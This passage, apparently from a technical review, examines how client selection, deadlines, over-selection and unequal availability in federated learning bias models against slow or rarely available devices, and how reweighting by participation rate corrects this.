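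These results are a good argument for planning rounds to avoid wasted uploads, but they show little about the people FedCS leaves out. The simulation assigned connection speeds without regard to which images a client held, so slow clients had the same kinds of images as fast ones, and accuracy was measured on a common test set. On real phones the data reflect how the owner uses the device, as *Hybrid-FL for Wireless Networks* (2019) points out, so speed and data may well be related. *A Comprehensive Survey On Client Selections in Federated Learning* (2023) warns that FedCS may favour better-equipped devices whose data don't represent the population.

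### What happened when 30% of clients were ineligible

A set of experiments from 2021 tested exclusion directly, starting with upload speeds that the US Federal Communications Commission had collected through apps on volunteers' phones in the first half of 2019. Of these users, 24% had speeds below 2 Mbit/s, while 51% had more than 8 Mbit/s. The researchers concluded that most phones have an adequate connection, but that speeds vary so widely that a threshold is unfair to a large minority.

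They then simulated training with 100%, 90%, 80% and 70% of clients eligible. For this they used the synthetic data of Li and colleagues, in which two numbers set how much clients differ from each other. With both at 0.5, a moderate level, FedAvg reached these accuracies:

| Eligible clients | FedAvg accuracy (%) | Loss compared with full eligibility (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 83.5 | – |
| 90% | 75.6 | 7.9 |
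| 80% | 64.1 | 19.4 |
| 70% | 62.6 | 20.9 |

The researchers also trained with q-FedAvg, an averaging rule that gives extra weight to clients with high error and so might protect slow clients better than other standard methods. The next table compares averages over clients under full eligibility and 70% eligibility.

| Data | Eligible | Average (%) | Worst tenth (%) | Best tenth (%) | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
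| Identical distributions | 100% | 72.5 | 43.2 | 91.9 | 179 |
| Identical distributions | 70% | 68.7 | 36.3 | 94.3 | 245 |
| Moderate differences (0.5, 0.5) | 100% | 66.2 | 22.5 | 98.3 | 536 |
| Moderate differences (0.5, 0.5) | 70% | 52.8 | 0 | 99.8 | 1,350 |
| Large differences (1, 1) | 100% | 64.2 | 7.7 | 100 | 937 |
| Large differences (1, 1) | 70% | 55.2 | 0 | 100 | 1,439 |

In the moderate case, accuracy fell from 22.5% to zero for the worst-served tenth of clients and rose slightly for the best-served tenth. A model with a single parameter shows how both can happen. Suppose the best value is 0 for the 76% of clients with fast connections and 10 for the 24% with slow ones. If everyone takes part with equal weight, the model settles at 2.4. If only the fast clients take part, it settles at 0, so their error falls from 2.4 to 0 while the slow clients' error grows from 7.6 to 10.

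q-FedAvg can't prevent this. However high an excluded client's error is, the server has no update from it to enlarge.

Results were more hopeful for pFedMe, a personalisation method in which each client trains its own model that stays close to the shared one. With fewer eligible clients, the shared model became considerably worse, but the accuracy of the personal models held up well. The personal models held up because pFedMe has every client train locally before selecting which ones upload. A phone with a poor connection can therefore still get a useful model, although this takes more computation and battery power. Per-FedAvg, another personalisation method, did lose accuracy when fewer clients were eligible.

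### How much weight these experiments can bear

The researchers estimate that a 2 Mbit/s cut-off would reduce FedAvg's accuracy by around 10% for the users in the speed data, but their own results suggest about twice that. The cut-off would leave 76% of users eligible, which lies between the 80% and 70% rows of the first table, where the loss is about 20 points. A loss of 10% roughly matches the 90% row.

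The size of the loss may also depend heavily on which clients are excluded. The loss grew by 11.5 points when the share of eligible clients fell from 90% to 80%, but by only 1.5 points when it fell from 80% to 70%. Exclusion in general would not produce such an uneven change.

The speed measurements came without training data, so the simulations used synthetic clients whose data had no real link to connection speed. When all clients drew their data from the same distribution, excluding 30% of them still led to an average loss of 3.8 points, presumably because there was less data or by chance. The loss was 13.4 points when clients' data differed moderately and 8.9 when they differed greatly, so perhaps five to ten points came from losing clients whose data were unlike the others'. The harm to slow users would be smaller than in the simulation if their data resemble everyone else's. But if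 slow connections are concentrated in rural areas or among poorer users, a speed threshold could remove most examples of a dialect or a medical condition, and the harm to those users could be greater.

The 24% figure is also a doubtful estimate of the share of users excluded. It comes from mobile broadband speeds, whereas phones in a system like Google's normally upload over wi-fi. Someone with slow mobile data would still pass the test if their wi-fi was fast, while people without wi-fi at home would usually be excluded regardless of speed. The volunteers may not be typical either. Networks have improved since 2019, when 5G had barely started in the United States, so the share below 2 Mbit/s is probably lower now. But models have also grown. A full update for a model with a billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes over half an hour to upload even at 8 Mbit/s, so a system that sends such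 updates would need a much higher threshold.

I would therefore treat the direction of the result as fairly reliable and the numbers as illustrations. *Are You Left Out?* (2022), which presents a smartwatch training system, likewise concludes that selecting devices by network capacity biases training. Its remedy is to let poorly connected watches take part, even though parts of their updates will be missing.

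### Giving slow clients a guaranteed turn

A less drastic remedy is to keep selecting mostly fast clients but guarantee the slow ones some share of the rounds. Research on this is fairly scarce. *A Systematic Literature Review on Client Selection in Federated Learning* (Smestad, 2023) reviewed 47 studies and found only three that focused mainly on fairness.

One influential method is RBCS-F, by Huang, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *An Efficiency-boosting Client Selection Scheme for Federated Learning with Fairness Guarantee*. The operator chooses a minimum share of rounds $g$ that every client should get in the long run. The server then keeps a running count $Z_i$ of how far behind each client is, which the paper calls a virtual queue:

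$$Z_i \leftarrow \max(Z_i + g - x_i,\ 0)$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if client $i$ took part in the round and 0 otherwise. With $g = 0.15$, a client that misses 20 rounds in a row builds up a backlog of 3. From the available clients, the server selects the group $S$ that minimises

$$V \max_{i \in S} T_i \;-\; \sum_{i \in S} Z_i$$

where $T_i$ is the predicted time that client $i$ needs and $V$ sets how much speed matters. The server predicts these times from each client's earlier rounds, its free computing power and its bandwidth. For a client with a short record it uses an optimistic estimate, so that a newcomer gets a chance to prove itself.

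With $V = 20$, one of the settings that Huang and colleagues tried, a client that would make the round one second longer adds 20 to the first term. To be selected on its own, it needs a backlog 20 higher than that of the client it displaces, which takes about 133 missed rounds. But the length of a round depends only on its slowest member. If eight equally slow clients are selected together, the round is still only one second longer, so each needs a backlog only 2.5 higher, which takes about 17 missed rounds. The rule therefore tends to select slow clients together, in occasional slow rounds.

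Huang and colleagues simulated 40 clients in four speed classes, with eight places per round and each client guaranteed a place in 15% of rounds on average. The guarantee takes up an average of six places per round and leaves two for the server to fill purely by speed. Huang and colleagues prove that every client gets its guaranteed share in the long run whatever the value of $V$, but training ends after a finite number of rounds. With a high $V$, slow clients wait longer for their first turns, and the number of times each client had been selected still varied a lot after 500 rounds.

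They then trained on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. Random selection, the most even method, had the highest final accuracy and took the longest. A version of FedCS was fastest at first but ended with lower accuracy, and RBCS-F came in between. Giving more weight to speed didn't always save time. In some CIFAR-10 runs, $V = 20$ reached a given accuracy sooner than $V = 50$, which had shorter rounds but needed too many more of them.

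A separate test varied both how evenly clients were selected and how much their data differed. More even selection gave higher final accuracy, especially on CIFAR-10, but the benefit didn't clearly grow as the clients' data became more different. Part of the gain therefore probably comes from using more data, whoever supplies it. The experiments measured accuracy on the shared test set, not whether the slow clients themselves got a better model.

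RBCS-F guarantees every client the same minimum selection rate. *Fairness-Aware Client Selection for Federated Learning* (2023) instead makes the queues depend on each client's reputation. This may help to keep out bad data, but clients then have to earn selection through their reputation.

### What fair selection costs in time and accuracy

Zaland, Awaysheh and colleagues (2025), in *Edge AI in Highly Volatile Environments*, compared several selection rules with 50 clients, of which 20 took part in each of 50 rounds. They measured how evenly the server spread the turns with Jain's index:

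$$J = \frac{\left(\sum_i s_i\right)^2}{N \sum_i s_i^2}$$

where $s_i$ is the number of times that client $i$ took part. The index is 1 if all clients have equal turns, and 0.4 if the same 20 of the 50 take part every time.

Both fair rules start from a score for a client's computing and connection speed. RBFF divides this score by one plus the client's number of earlier turns. The other, which the paper calls RBCSF, subtracts a penalty for earlier turns. It is much simpler than Huang and colleagues' original RBCS-F and has no guaranteed share, so its results don't test the original method. The table shows the case where clients' speeds stayed fixed and each client held only two classes of data. Times are in thousands of seconds.

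| Selection rule | Jain's index | EMNIST: accuracy (%) / time | Fashion-MNIST: accuracy (%) / time | CIFAR-10: accuracy (%) / time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.97 | 31.6 / 25.5 | 68.1 / 18.5 | 18.9 / 18.6 |
| RBFF | 0.87–0.88 | 35.0 / 24.0 | 68.9 / 17.1 | 20.7 / 15.8 |
| RBCSF (simplified) | 0.73–0.78 | 29.9 / 26.6 | 61.7 / 17.1 | 24.4 / 15.2 |
| Fastest connections | 0.40 | 28.6 / 21.0 | 63.3 / 16.2 | 24.4 / 16.2 |
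| Fastest processors | 0.40 | 29.7 / 17.5 | 61.6 / 13.4 | 16.2 / 15.4 |

Random selection took 14% to 21% longer than always choosing the fastest connections. By the same comparison, RBFF took 14% longer on EMNIST (handwritten letters and digits) and 5% longer on Fashion-MNIST, but was slightly faster on CIFAR-10. The delays were modest in these simulations, where the fastest connection was only about five times as fast as the slowest.

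The accuracy differences are harder to interpret. Random selection ignores speed, so its accuracy should be about the same whether speeds stay fixed or change. But when Zaland and colleagues let speeds vary from round to round, its accuracy rose by 6.6 points on EMNIST and 4.8 on CIFAR-10, and fell by 4.7 on Fashion-MNIST. Chance alone can evidently produce gaps of about that size, and most of the gaps in the table are no larger. The study gives little reason to think that fair selection makes the shared model less accurate, but it doesn't establish that fair selection improves accuracy either.

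In the runs with changing speeds, every rule scored above 0.95 on Jain's index, even those that always picked the fastest clients. The simulation drew new speeds for each client in every round, so no client stayed slow for long. A phone in a village with poor coverage does stay slow, so the runs with fixed speeds are more informative for such clients.

Selection rules also can't help clients that are rarely available. In Huang and colleagues' simulation, every client was available 80% of the time, far more than a guarantee of 15% of the rounds requires. But more than a fifth of the 1,000 phones with activity records were charging and on wi-fi less than 5% of the time. If training runs around the clock, no selection rule can include those phones in 15% of the rounds unless the operator relaxes the eligibility conditions.

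## Which selected devices fail to report, and what that does to accuracy

A phone selected for a training round has no influence on the model in that round if its update arrives after the server stops accepting updates. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) includes a log from Google's production system in which 22% of training sessions finished an update that arrived too late, and another 2% broke off early.

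### How a round closes in Google's system

An Android phone that is idle, charging and on an unmetered network contacts the server from time to time. Tens of thousands of phones may do so in the same period. The server picks a few hundred of them at random and tells the others when to try again. If the owner picks up or unplugs the phone during training, the phone aborts the training.

The server waits for a target number of phones before it starts a round. If too few turn up within a time limit, it either starts with a smaller group or abandons the round, depending on a minimum the operator sets. *On the Impact of Device and Behavioral Heterogeneity in Federated Learning* (2021) found that a high minimum caused more rounds to fail before they began and lowered the model's average performance, especially on a task with a small population of clients.

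Because some phones will fail, the server invites more than it needs, which is called over-selection. If it needs $M$ updates and expects a fraction $d$ of the phones not to contribute, *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, by Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues, gives the number of invitations as

$$M' = \frac{M}{1-d}$$

Google's server typically invites 130% of its target number of phones, which corresponds to a $d$ of about 23%, but only 6% to 10% of phones drop out because of errors, lost connections or a change in their condition. The rest of the surplus lets the server ignore the slowest phones. For example, if it needs 300 updates, invites 390 phones and 8% of them fail, about 359 could eventually report. The server closes the round after the first 300 and doesn't use the work of the other 59.

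A log of nearly 1.5 million training sessions covers one group of phones, mostly in a single time zone. For every phone that broke off, eleven completed their training but reported too late. Most of the lost updates were therefore lost because the server had stopped waiting, and relatively few because of flat batteries or broken connections.

Google's main safeguard against a biased model was to test each new model on live users and compare it with the old one before releasing it. Bonawitz and colleagues had not seen unequal participation cause a problem in these tests, though they say this probably depends on the application and the population. A live test can reveal that a model is worse overall, but harm to a small group of users would be much harder to notice unless Google broke down the results by group.

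### Why phones with a lot of data miss the cut

Once a round is under way, phones with better connections, faster processors, fewer other programs running and less data to process are more likely to be among the first to report. Kairouz and colleagues call this advantage "survival bias". Phones that are available only at the quietest or busiest hours may also take part less than others, because the server can't start a round when very few phones are available, and each phone has only a small chance of selection when very many are.

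As under the FedCS deadlines, devices with more data are at a disadvantage because their training takes longer. A phone with six times as many examples as another has to process them six times as fast to finish training at the same time.

Huba, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Papaya*, measured the effect in Meta's production system. They trained a next-word prediction model on a population of nearly 100 million Android phones. Each phone made one pass over its data, with a four-minute limit. Training times varied more than 100-fold between phones, and the slowest phones often had the most examples. When the server waited for all 1,000 phones in a round, the average round took 21 times as long as the average phone took to train.

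The next table shows the results after one million updates. Perplexity is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The middle columns show clients at the 75th and 99th percentiles by amount of data.

| Training | All clients | 75th percentile | 99th percentile | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without over-selection | 68.38 | 66.64 | 47.82 | 130.6 |
| With 30% over-selection | 72.97 | 73.10 | 73.24 | 18.6 |

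Over-selection made training seven times as fast, but it raised perplexity by about 7% overall and by 53% for the clients with the most data, who had previously received by far the best predictions. The cumulative distributions of participating clients with and without over-selection differed by only 6.6 percentage points at most, but the difference was among the slowest phones, which included many of those with the most data.

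With over-selection, perplexity was about 73 in all three groups, which was more even than before but worse for every group.

The comparison is a little unfair to over-selection because it gives both methods the same number of updates. An operator with 18.6 hours rather than 130.6 would get only about a seventh as many updates by waiting for every phone. Huba and colleagues therefore recommend asynchronous training, where updates can arrive at any time. This method took 18.3 hours to collect the same number of updates and showed no such bias.

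### One week in the life of 136,000 phones

Google and Meta measured their own systems but didn't release detailed records of individual phones. For *Characterizing Impacts of Heterogeneity in Federated Learning upon Large-Scale Smartphone Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021) collected such records through a keyboard app. The app logged each change in battery, screen or network state on 136,000 phones for one week from 31 January 2020. Most of the users lived in Southeast Asia and Latin America.

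Yang and colleagues then used the records to simulate training. A phone could take part only while it was idle, charging and on wi-fi, and the server selected 100 of the available phones per round by default. Simulated phones also differed in training speed and connection speed. The researchers matched the over a thousand types of phone in the data to three phone models whose training speed they had measured, and they based connection speeds on measurements from 30 volunteers. They compared the results with an ideal case in which every phone was always available and had the same mid-range hardware.

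Two of the four tasks were classifying images of handwriting (Femnist) and of celebrities' faces (Celeba). The other two were predicting the next word in Reddit comments and in text from users of the keyboard app (M-Type). Each task ran with 1, 5 and 20 local passes over the data. Under realistic conditions, accuracy fell by an average of 0.5% on Celeba, 2.3% on Femnist, 4% on Reddit and 9.2% on M-Type. Training took 1.74 times as long on average, and 2.32 times in the worst case.

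The 9.2% fall in accuracy on M-Type must be relative, because the standard model predicted fewer than 10% of words correctly even under ideal conditions. The fall was therefore less than one percentage point. A relative loss of that size still matters for a keyboard, but it is much smaller than the losses of about 20 points in the experiments that made 20% or 30% of clients ineligible.

Participation became much more unequal with realistic availability. The most active 30% of phones did 81% of all the computation, compared with 54% in the ideal case, where phones already differed in how much data they had. When the model reached its target accuracy, after 6 to 24 hours, more than 30% of phones had never taken part. It took more than 48 hours for every phone to take part, compared with under 12 hours in the ideal case.

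The 30% figure depends on the size of the simulation and the length of training, and missing phones do little harm if those that take part are a random sample. The comparison with the ideal case is more informative because it shows that some phones were much more likely to take part than others.

### Failed uploads and lost accuracy had different causes

On average, 11.6% of the selected phones failed to deliver an update in a given round. This was with the deadline that made training fastest overall, since a tighter deadline would have caused more failures. Yang and colleagues sorted the failures into three kinds:

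- A phone had a *network failure* if communication took more than three times as long as average. This typically affected less than 5% of phones, whatever the deadline.
- An *interruption* meant that the phone stopped meeting the conditions. The owner had started using it in about 46% of these cases, it had stopped charging in 37%, and its network had changed in 18%.
- In a *training failure*, the phone took too long to train. Such failures made up the majority under tight deadlines. Even with the best deadline, some cheap phones with a lot of data still failed.

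So slow connections caused relatively few failures. But this is weak evidence about people with poor connections, because the simulation selected only phones on wi-fi.

Because communication took little of the time, compressing the updates also did little to speed up training. Most phones needed less than 30 seconds to download the model and upload their update, but one to five minutes to train with five passes. The most successful method, Structured Updates, reduced updates on Femnist to 6.7% of their original size but shortened training by only 7%. On M-Type, it made training 1.3 times as long. The other two methods, Gradient Dropping and SignSGD, made training 1.3 to 3.5 times as long on both tasks, because the model improved more slowly with compressed updates and needed more rounds. Compression might help more on mobile networks, but the study didn't test that.

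Yang and colleagues also simulated differences in availability and hardware separately. The table shows how each changed the results compared with ideal phones.

| What differed between phones | M-Type: loss of accuracy | M-Type: training time | Femnist: loss of accuracy | Femnist: training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | 9.5% | 1.72× | 1.1% | 2.34× |
| Hardware | 0.4% | 1.26× | 0.1% | 2.62× |

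On M-Type, hardware differences made 14% of selected phones fail, while differences in availability made only 2.5% fail. Yet availability accounted for nearly all the lost accuracy, probably because it mainly affects which phones the server can select. The server can rarely select a phone that is hardly ever charging and on wi-fi, so that phone doesn't appear in the failure statistics and the model learns almost nothing from its data. A slow phone may fail in one round but succeed in another, so the model can still learn from its data.

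An operator who watches only the failure rate could therefore miss the greater problem. Kairouz and colleagues suggest tracking how often each device is expected to contribute, which accounts for both kinds of loss. Differences in this rate between devices are a rough measure of bias.

The results for FedProx, which lets slower phones do less work, support the same conclusion. Although it was designed to handle differences in hardware, it had hardly any advantage over FedAvg under realistic conditions. Its accuracy fell by 7.5% on M-Type and 1.2% on Femnist. Only 51.3% of phones had taken part by the time it reached the target accuracy.

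### Did realistic conditions make the model less fair?

Yang and colleagues conclude that differences between phones undermine fairness, mainly because q-FedAvg, which gives extra weight to clients with high error, became less effective. Under ideal conditions, the variance in its accuracy across clients was 26.3% lower than FedAvg's on Femnist and 10.5% lower on M-Type. Under realistic conditions, it was only 21.7% and 3.7% lower. The full results suggest a different interpretation. Here, "worst tenth" and "best tenth" mean the accuracy at the 10th and 90th percentiles of clients.

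| Data | Conditions | Method | Average (%) | Worst tenth (%) | Best tenth (%) | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Femnist | Ideal | FedAvg | 82.13 | 61.1 | 97.2 | 213 |
| Femnist | Ideal | q-FedAvg | 82.66 | 64.7 | 95.1 | 157 |
| Femnist | Realistic | FedAvg | 81.22 | 61.1 | 94.9 | 203 |
| Femnist | Realistic | q-FedAvg | 81.24 | 64.7 | 95.1 | 159 |
| M-Type | Ideal | FedAvg | 8.15 | 2.33 | 13.5 | 19 |
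| M-Type | Ideal | q-FedAvg | 7.78 | 2.33 | 13.0 | 17 |
| M-Type | Realistic | FedAvg | 7.47 | 2.27 | 12.3 | 16.2 |
| M-Type | Realistic | q-FedAvg | 7.47 | 2.33 | 12.4 | 15.6 |

q-FedAvg's own variance hardly changed on Femnist and fell on M-Type. Its advantage shrank mainly because FedAvg became more even. Accuracy for the worst tenth stayed the same in three of the four comparisons and fell by 0.06 points in the other. With FedAvg, the best-served clients lost the most, 2.3 points on Femnist and 1.2 on M-Type. This is a mild case of levelling down, and it gives little support to the idea that poorly served clients did worse.

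The experiment was also unlikely to reveal such harm, because the researchers assigned the phone records to the training data at random. Phones that rarely took part therefore had the same kinds of images or text as the others, and the model could learn most of what it needed to serve them from other phones. In reality, people who seldom have wi-fi may write differently from people who usually have it.

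Yang and colleagues checked whether random assignment mattered. For M-Type, the text and the phone records came from the same group of users, so they could run the simulation with each person's text matched to that person's own record. The difference from random matching was very small compared with the large gap between ideal and realistic conditions. For this keyboard app, there seems to be no strong connection between availability and what people type, at least none that affects the model as a whole. But the check didn't include separate results for people who were rarely available, and they could have received worse predictions without much change in the overall result.

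### When people with cheap phones have different data

The connection was much clearer in a recommender system at Meta that serves billions of people. In *Towards Fair Federated Recommendation Learning*, Maeng, Lu and colleagues (2022) divided users' devices into low-end, mid-range and high-end, and counted how often each value of an important feature, which they don't name, occurred in each group. One common value occurred mostly among users of low-end devices, and another was very rare among them. These differences disappeared when the researchers assigned users to the three groups at random, as earlier simulations had done.

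Maeng and colleagues also trained a recommendation model on real data with and without the low-end devices. Leaving those devices out reduced accuracy 17.6 times as much for their users as for the average user. They published only this ratio, so the actual loss could be large or small. But the ratio shows that someone looking only at average accuracy could miss nearly all the harm to the excluded users.

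Maeng and colleagues' finding doesn't necessarily contradict the check on M-Type, because they looked at how powerful phones were, whereas the check concerned when phones were available. A phone's price may be more closely tied to its owner's income, country and interests than its charging hours are. Recommendations probably also depend more on these differences between owners than next-word predictions do.

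To study the effect in detail, Maeng and colleagues built a simulator that can make the connection between device and data stronger or weaker. They ran it on advertising data from Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, and on film ratings from MovieLens. For each group of devices, they measured the relative change in accuracy caused by a time-saving method and then took the largest difference between any two groups. On the Taobao data, with two different models, excluding low-end devices led to these differences:

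| Connection between device and data | First model (DLRM) | Second model (DIN) |
|---|---|---|
| None (random assignment) | 1.84% | 1.06% |
| Very strong | 29% | 43.7% |

A simulation with random assignment would thus understate the unfairness by a factor of about 16 for one model and 41 for the other. But these factors come from the most extreme setting, and the simulated data that Maeng and colleagues describe as similar to Meta's had a much weaker connection. A gap of 29% is also implausibly large for a typical system. The first model's AUC, a measure of accuracy, was about 0.60 before any exclusion, and guessing would score 0.50. A relative gap of 29% would be about 0.17, more than the model's entire advantage of about 0.10 over guessing.

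The simulator also tested over-selection, in which the server selects 20% more phones than it needs and drops the slowest. For one model on the Taobao data, this too reduced accuracy most for low-end devices. Excluding those devices was the least fair of all the methods. On the film ratings, the average difference between groups was about a tenth as large as on the Taobao data. Maeng and colleagues suggest that people largely agree on which films are good, so a model can learn about one group's preferences from another's.

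Overall accuracy was a poor guide to which method treated the groups most evenly. When device type and data were strongly connected, excluding low-end devices lowered the first model's accuracy on the Taobao data by 1.26%. Having weaker devices send updates with fewer bits per number lowered it by 2.64%, so an operator looking only at the average would prefer exclusion. But the largest gap between groups was 22.4% with exclusion and 4.6% with reduced precision.

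### Evidence from newer systems

Public data on which devices fail to report before a round closes is scarce, and the figures from Google and Meta are several years old. Phones have become faster since then, but developers also want to train larger models on them, so the share of phones that finish in time could have risen or fallen.

*FLOSS* (Goetze, Felten and colleagues, 2025) considers updates that go missing because people opt out of training, which many privacy agreements now allow. Someone might opt out because their data are sensitive or because the model works badly for them. In the second case, the model loses the data that could improve it most. In a small simulation with a simple classification task, adding more clients didn't make up for the missing ones unless the server corrected for how likely each client was to respond.

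Morishita (2026), in *Who Trains Matters*, distinguishes phones that drop out of a round from phones that never enrolled, for example because they are too old or their owners didn't consent. If the enrolled phones are unlike the rest, a server could compensate perfectly for every dropout and still train for the wrong population. The experiments use synthetic data, so they confirm the logic but don't show how large the problem is in practice.

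The best recent evidence from a real deployment comes from collecting statistics, a simpler task than training. *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024) describes queries at Meta that ran on nearly 100 million Android phones. Each phone sends a single report per query and keeps trying, up to twice a day, until the server confirms receipt. In tests on network response times, coverage rose steadily to around 85% of data points. A slow or interrupted phone can still be counted because the server doesn't close the query after the first few hundred reports.

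This approach is hard to use in training, because each round starts from the previous round's result. Google's next-word model needed 3,000 rounds, which took five days at two to three minutes each. If the server had kept every round open for a day so that more phones could report, training would have taken over eight years.

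## What missing updates do to the model, and how reweighting corrects it

The more often a client's updates go missing, the less influence it has on the model. If client $i$ has aggregation weight $p_i$ and participation rate $q_i$, its effective weight is proportional to $p_i q_i$. Suppose two groups of phones hold equal amounts of data, but 90% of the first group's updates reach the average and only 30% of the second group's do. The first group then has 75% of the influence and the second has 25%.

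### Why influence is proportional to $p_i q_i$

Suppose the server multiplies each arriving update by its fixed weight and adds nothing for missing clients. Let $A_i$ be 1 if client $i$'s update arrives in a round and 0 if it doesn't. On average $A_i$ equals $q_i$, so if arrival doesn't depend on what the update contains, the average step is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i A_i\, p_i\, \Delta_i\Big] = \sum_i p_i q_i\, \Delta_i$$

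Dividing each coefficient by their total gives the clients' shares:

$$w_i = \frac{p_i q_i}{\sum_j p_j q_j}$$

*A Lightweight Method for Tackling Unknown Participation Statistics in Federated Averaging* (Wang and Ji, 2023) proves that FedAvg then minimises the surrogate objective $\sum_i w_i F_i(x)$ instead of the intended one. The proof assumes that learning rates are suitable, that all clients take the same number of local steps, and that each client's updates arrive with a fixed probability, independently from round to round. If clients also take different numbers of local steps, the effective weight is roughly proportional to $p_i q_i \tau_i$.

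*Efficient Federated Learning against Heterogeneous and Non-stationary Client Unavailability* (2024) uses two equally weighted clients to illustrate the problem. Their best values for a one-number model are 0 and 100, and the intended optimum is 50. If they participate at rates of 0.9 and 0.3 respectively, the formula gives 25.

The formula is exact if the server keeps the weights fixed. Many servers instead rescale the weights of the arriving updates to sum to one, which makes it an approximation. With the two clients above, both updates arrive in 27% of rounds, only the reliable client's in 63%, only the other's in 3%, and neither in 7%. A client that arrives alone gets all the weight in that round. The reliable client's average share of the rounds that go ahead is therefore

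$$\frac{0.27/2 + 0.63}{0.93} \approx 82\%$$

and the model settles at about 18 rather than 25. With ten clients, five of each kind, the reliable group's share is 76.9%, and with a hundred it is 75.2%. The approximation is very good for rounds with many phones but can be poor for a handful of hospitals.

Rescaling causes no such error if the server draws the client for each place in a round independently, choosing client $i$ with probability $p_i$, and gives the updates that arrive equal weight in the average. Each update that arrives then comes from client $i$ with probability exactly $w_i$, however many others arrive.

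### Random loss slows training, systematic loss moves the solution

If all clients have the same participation rate, $q_i$ cancels out of the formula and each client keeps its intended share. Random loss of this kind only makes training slower or noisier. For example, with fixed weights and a rate of 0.5, the average step is half as long as it would be with full participation.

*Toward Understanding Federated Learning over Unreliable Networks* (Feng, Arafa and colleagues, 2024) studies the case where every client can connect with the same probability in each round and the server chooses among those that are connected. When connections are reliable, training speeds up if the server has more channels or prioritizes the clients it has gone longest without hearing from. Neither measure helps much when connections are very unreliable, because few clients are connected and the server has little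 choice. Adding momentum to the server's steps did help.

Lost updates cause a systematic error when participation rates differ between clients whose data also differ. They change the training objective, so more training doesn't remove the error, as with unequal numbers of local steps. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) derive a bound in *Robust Federated Learning in Unreliable Wireless Networks* in which this part of the error disappears if clients' data are identically distributed, even if some clients fail far more often than others.

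Their experiments show the difference. They simulated 20 clients with equal amounts of data and ten places per round. Twelve clients always got their updates through, two failed half the time, two failed 80% of the time and four always failed. They either shuffled the data among all clients or gave each client only two of the ten classes, with the unreliable clients holding the last four classes. The table shows accuracy on the ordinary test set.

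| Data | No failures (%) | FedAvg with failures (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, shuffled | 96.0 | 95.9 | 0.2 |
| MNIST, two classes per client | 91.3 | 84.1 | 7.2 |
| CIFAR-10, shuffled | 86.2 | 84.5 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10, two classes per client | 77.0 | 68.6 | 8.5 |

The same failures did far more damage when they were concentrated among clients that held particular classes. The formula puts the influence of the last two classes at only 3% instead of 20%, because updates from two of the four clients that held them never arrived and updates from the other two rarely did.

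Another experiment is harder to interpret. *Efficient Federated Learning against Heterogeneous and Non-stationary Client Unavailability* describes training on SVHN, photographs of house numbers, with 100 clients whose availability rises and falls in a 20-round cycle. Stronger swings reduced accuracy by more than 10%, which the paper presents as evidence of bias. But every client had the same availability in any given round, so the swings favoured none of them. The stronger swings also lowered average availability from 9% to 5%, and fewer updates per round could explain part of the drop in accuracy.

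### Why some studies find that failures hardly matter

In two studies of unreliable clients, dropouts reduced accuracy only a little. Both studies measured the model's overall accuracy, which can hide harm to a small client.

In *Keep It Simple*, Huang, Sohail and colleagues (2023) trained a model to recognise weeds in pasture images from three rural sites. Site A had about 60,000 examples, site B about 30,000 and site C about 6,000. A and B had three weed species and grass, while C had just one weed species and grass. They made one site at a time drop out at random. When A took part in 75% of rounds, accuracy was almost unchanged, and at 25% it fell by less than 15%. When B or C dropped out instead, accuracy fell by less than 5%.

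This is good evidence that training doesn't collapse when a site is often absent, but it is little evidence of how accurate the model is at site C. If the test set had the same mix of sites as the data, about 6% of it came from C, so a drop in accuracy at C from 90% to 45% would have lowered overall accuracy by only about three points. C also shared its two classes with the other sites, so the model could learn them without C if the images looked similar.

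Huang and colleagues also separated failed uploads from failed downloads. Failed uploads reduced accuracy by less than 4%, while failed downloads did more damage. A site that misses a download continues training from an outdated model and still sends the result to the server, which may be worse than sending nothing.

In *Surviving the Edge*, Mwanje, Obadofin and colleagues (2026) tested Flower, a prominent federated learning framework, under network conditions meant to resemble those in parts of Africa. Accuracy didn't change significantly until 90% of clients failed, although training took 23% longer. In their summary, they are more cautious and count only failure rates below 50% as acceptable.

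They also slowed the network and made it lose packets. Packet loss below 30% had no effect because the transport protocol resends lost packets. Between 30% and 50%, accuracy fell by only 0.3%, but training time rose by 220%. Training failed completely above 50% packet loss or a one-way delay of five seconds.

Mwanje and colleagues applied these network conditions at the server's end, so they affected all clients equally. Updates were therefore lost at random, which should mainly slow training, and it did. In practice, the loss would probably be systematic. The paper puts typical delays at 100 to 300 milliseconds and packet loss at 5–10% in African cities, compared with 500 to 3,000 milliseconds and 10–30% in rural areas. In a federation that includes both, rural clients would miss more rounds.

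These studies therefore don't contradict those that found serious harm. The speed-threshold experiments reported accuracy for each client, and in some cases it fell to zero for the worst-served tenth. But those experiments excluded clients completely, whereas the model can still learn something from a site that joins a quarter of the rounds.

### Multiplying by $1/q_i$, and what it costs

If the server knows the participation rates, it can multiply each arriving update by $1/q_i$. A client whose updates arrive 30% of the time then counts 3.33 times as much when one arrives, and its average weight is the intended $q_i \times p_i / q_i = p_i$. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. As with Horvath and colleagues' correction for unequal selection, the server must not rescale the weights to sum to one.

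The price is noise. The multiplier $A_i/q_i$ is 0 in some rounds and $1/q_i$ in others, with an average of 1 and a variance of

$$\frac{1-q_i}{q_i}$$

If a device's update is weighted by 1/p when it takes part and by zero when it doesn't, the variance of that weight is (1 − p)/p. This is 0.11 for a participation rate p of 0.9, 2.33 for 0.3 and 49 for 0.02. A phone that takes part in one round out of fifty would get fifty times its normal weight in that round, so a single unusual batch of data could push the model a long way. Smaller learning rates reduce the problem but slow training.

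Wang and colleagues tested a scheme that divides by each client's success probability and found it very unstable. On CIFAR-10 it ended at 10% accuracy, no better than guessing. On MNIST its average training loss exceeded $10^{28}$, although with two classes per client it still reached 86.1% accuracy, higher than FedAvg. The instability probably comes partly from applying the correction to whole models rather than to updates. If the weights in a round add up to 1.3, averaging identical models makes every parameter 30% larger, whereas applying the same weights to updates only makes the step 30% longer. Wang and Ji applied the correction to updates, and it improved accuracy even though some clients took part in only 2% of rounds.

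No multiplier can help a client with a participation rate of zero, such as one below a speed threshold.

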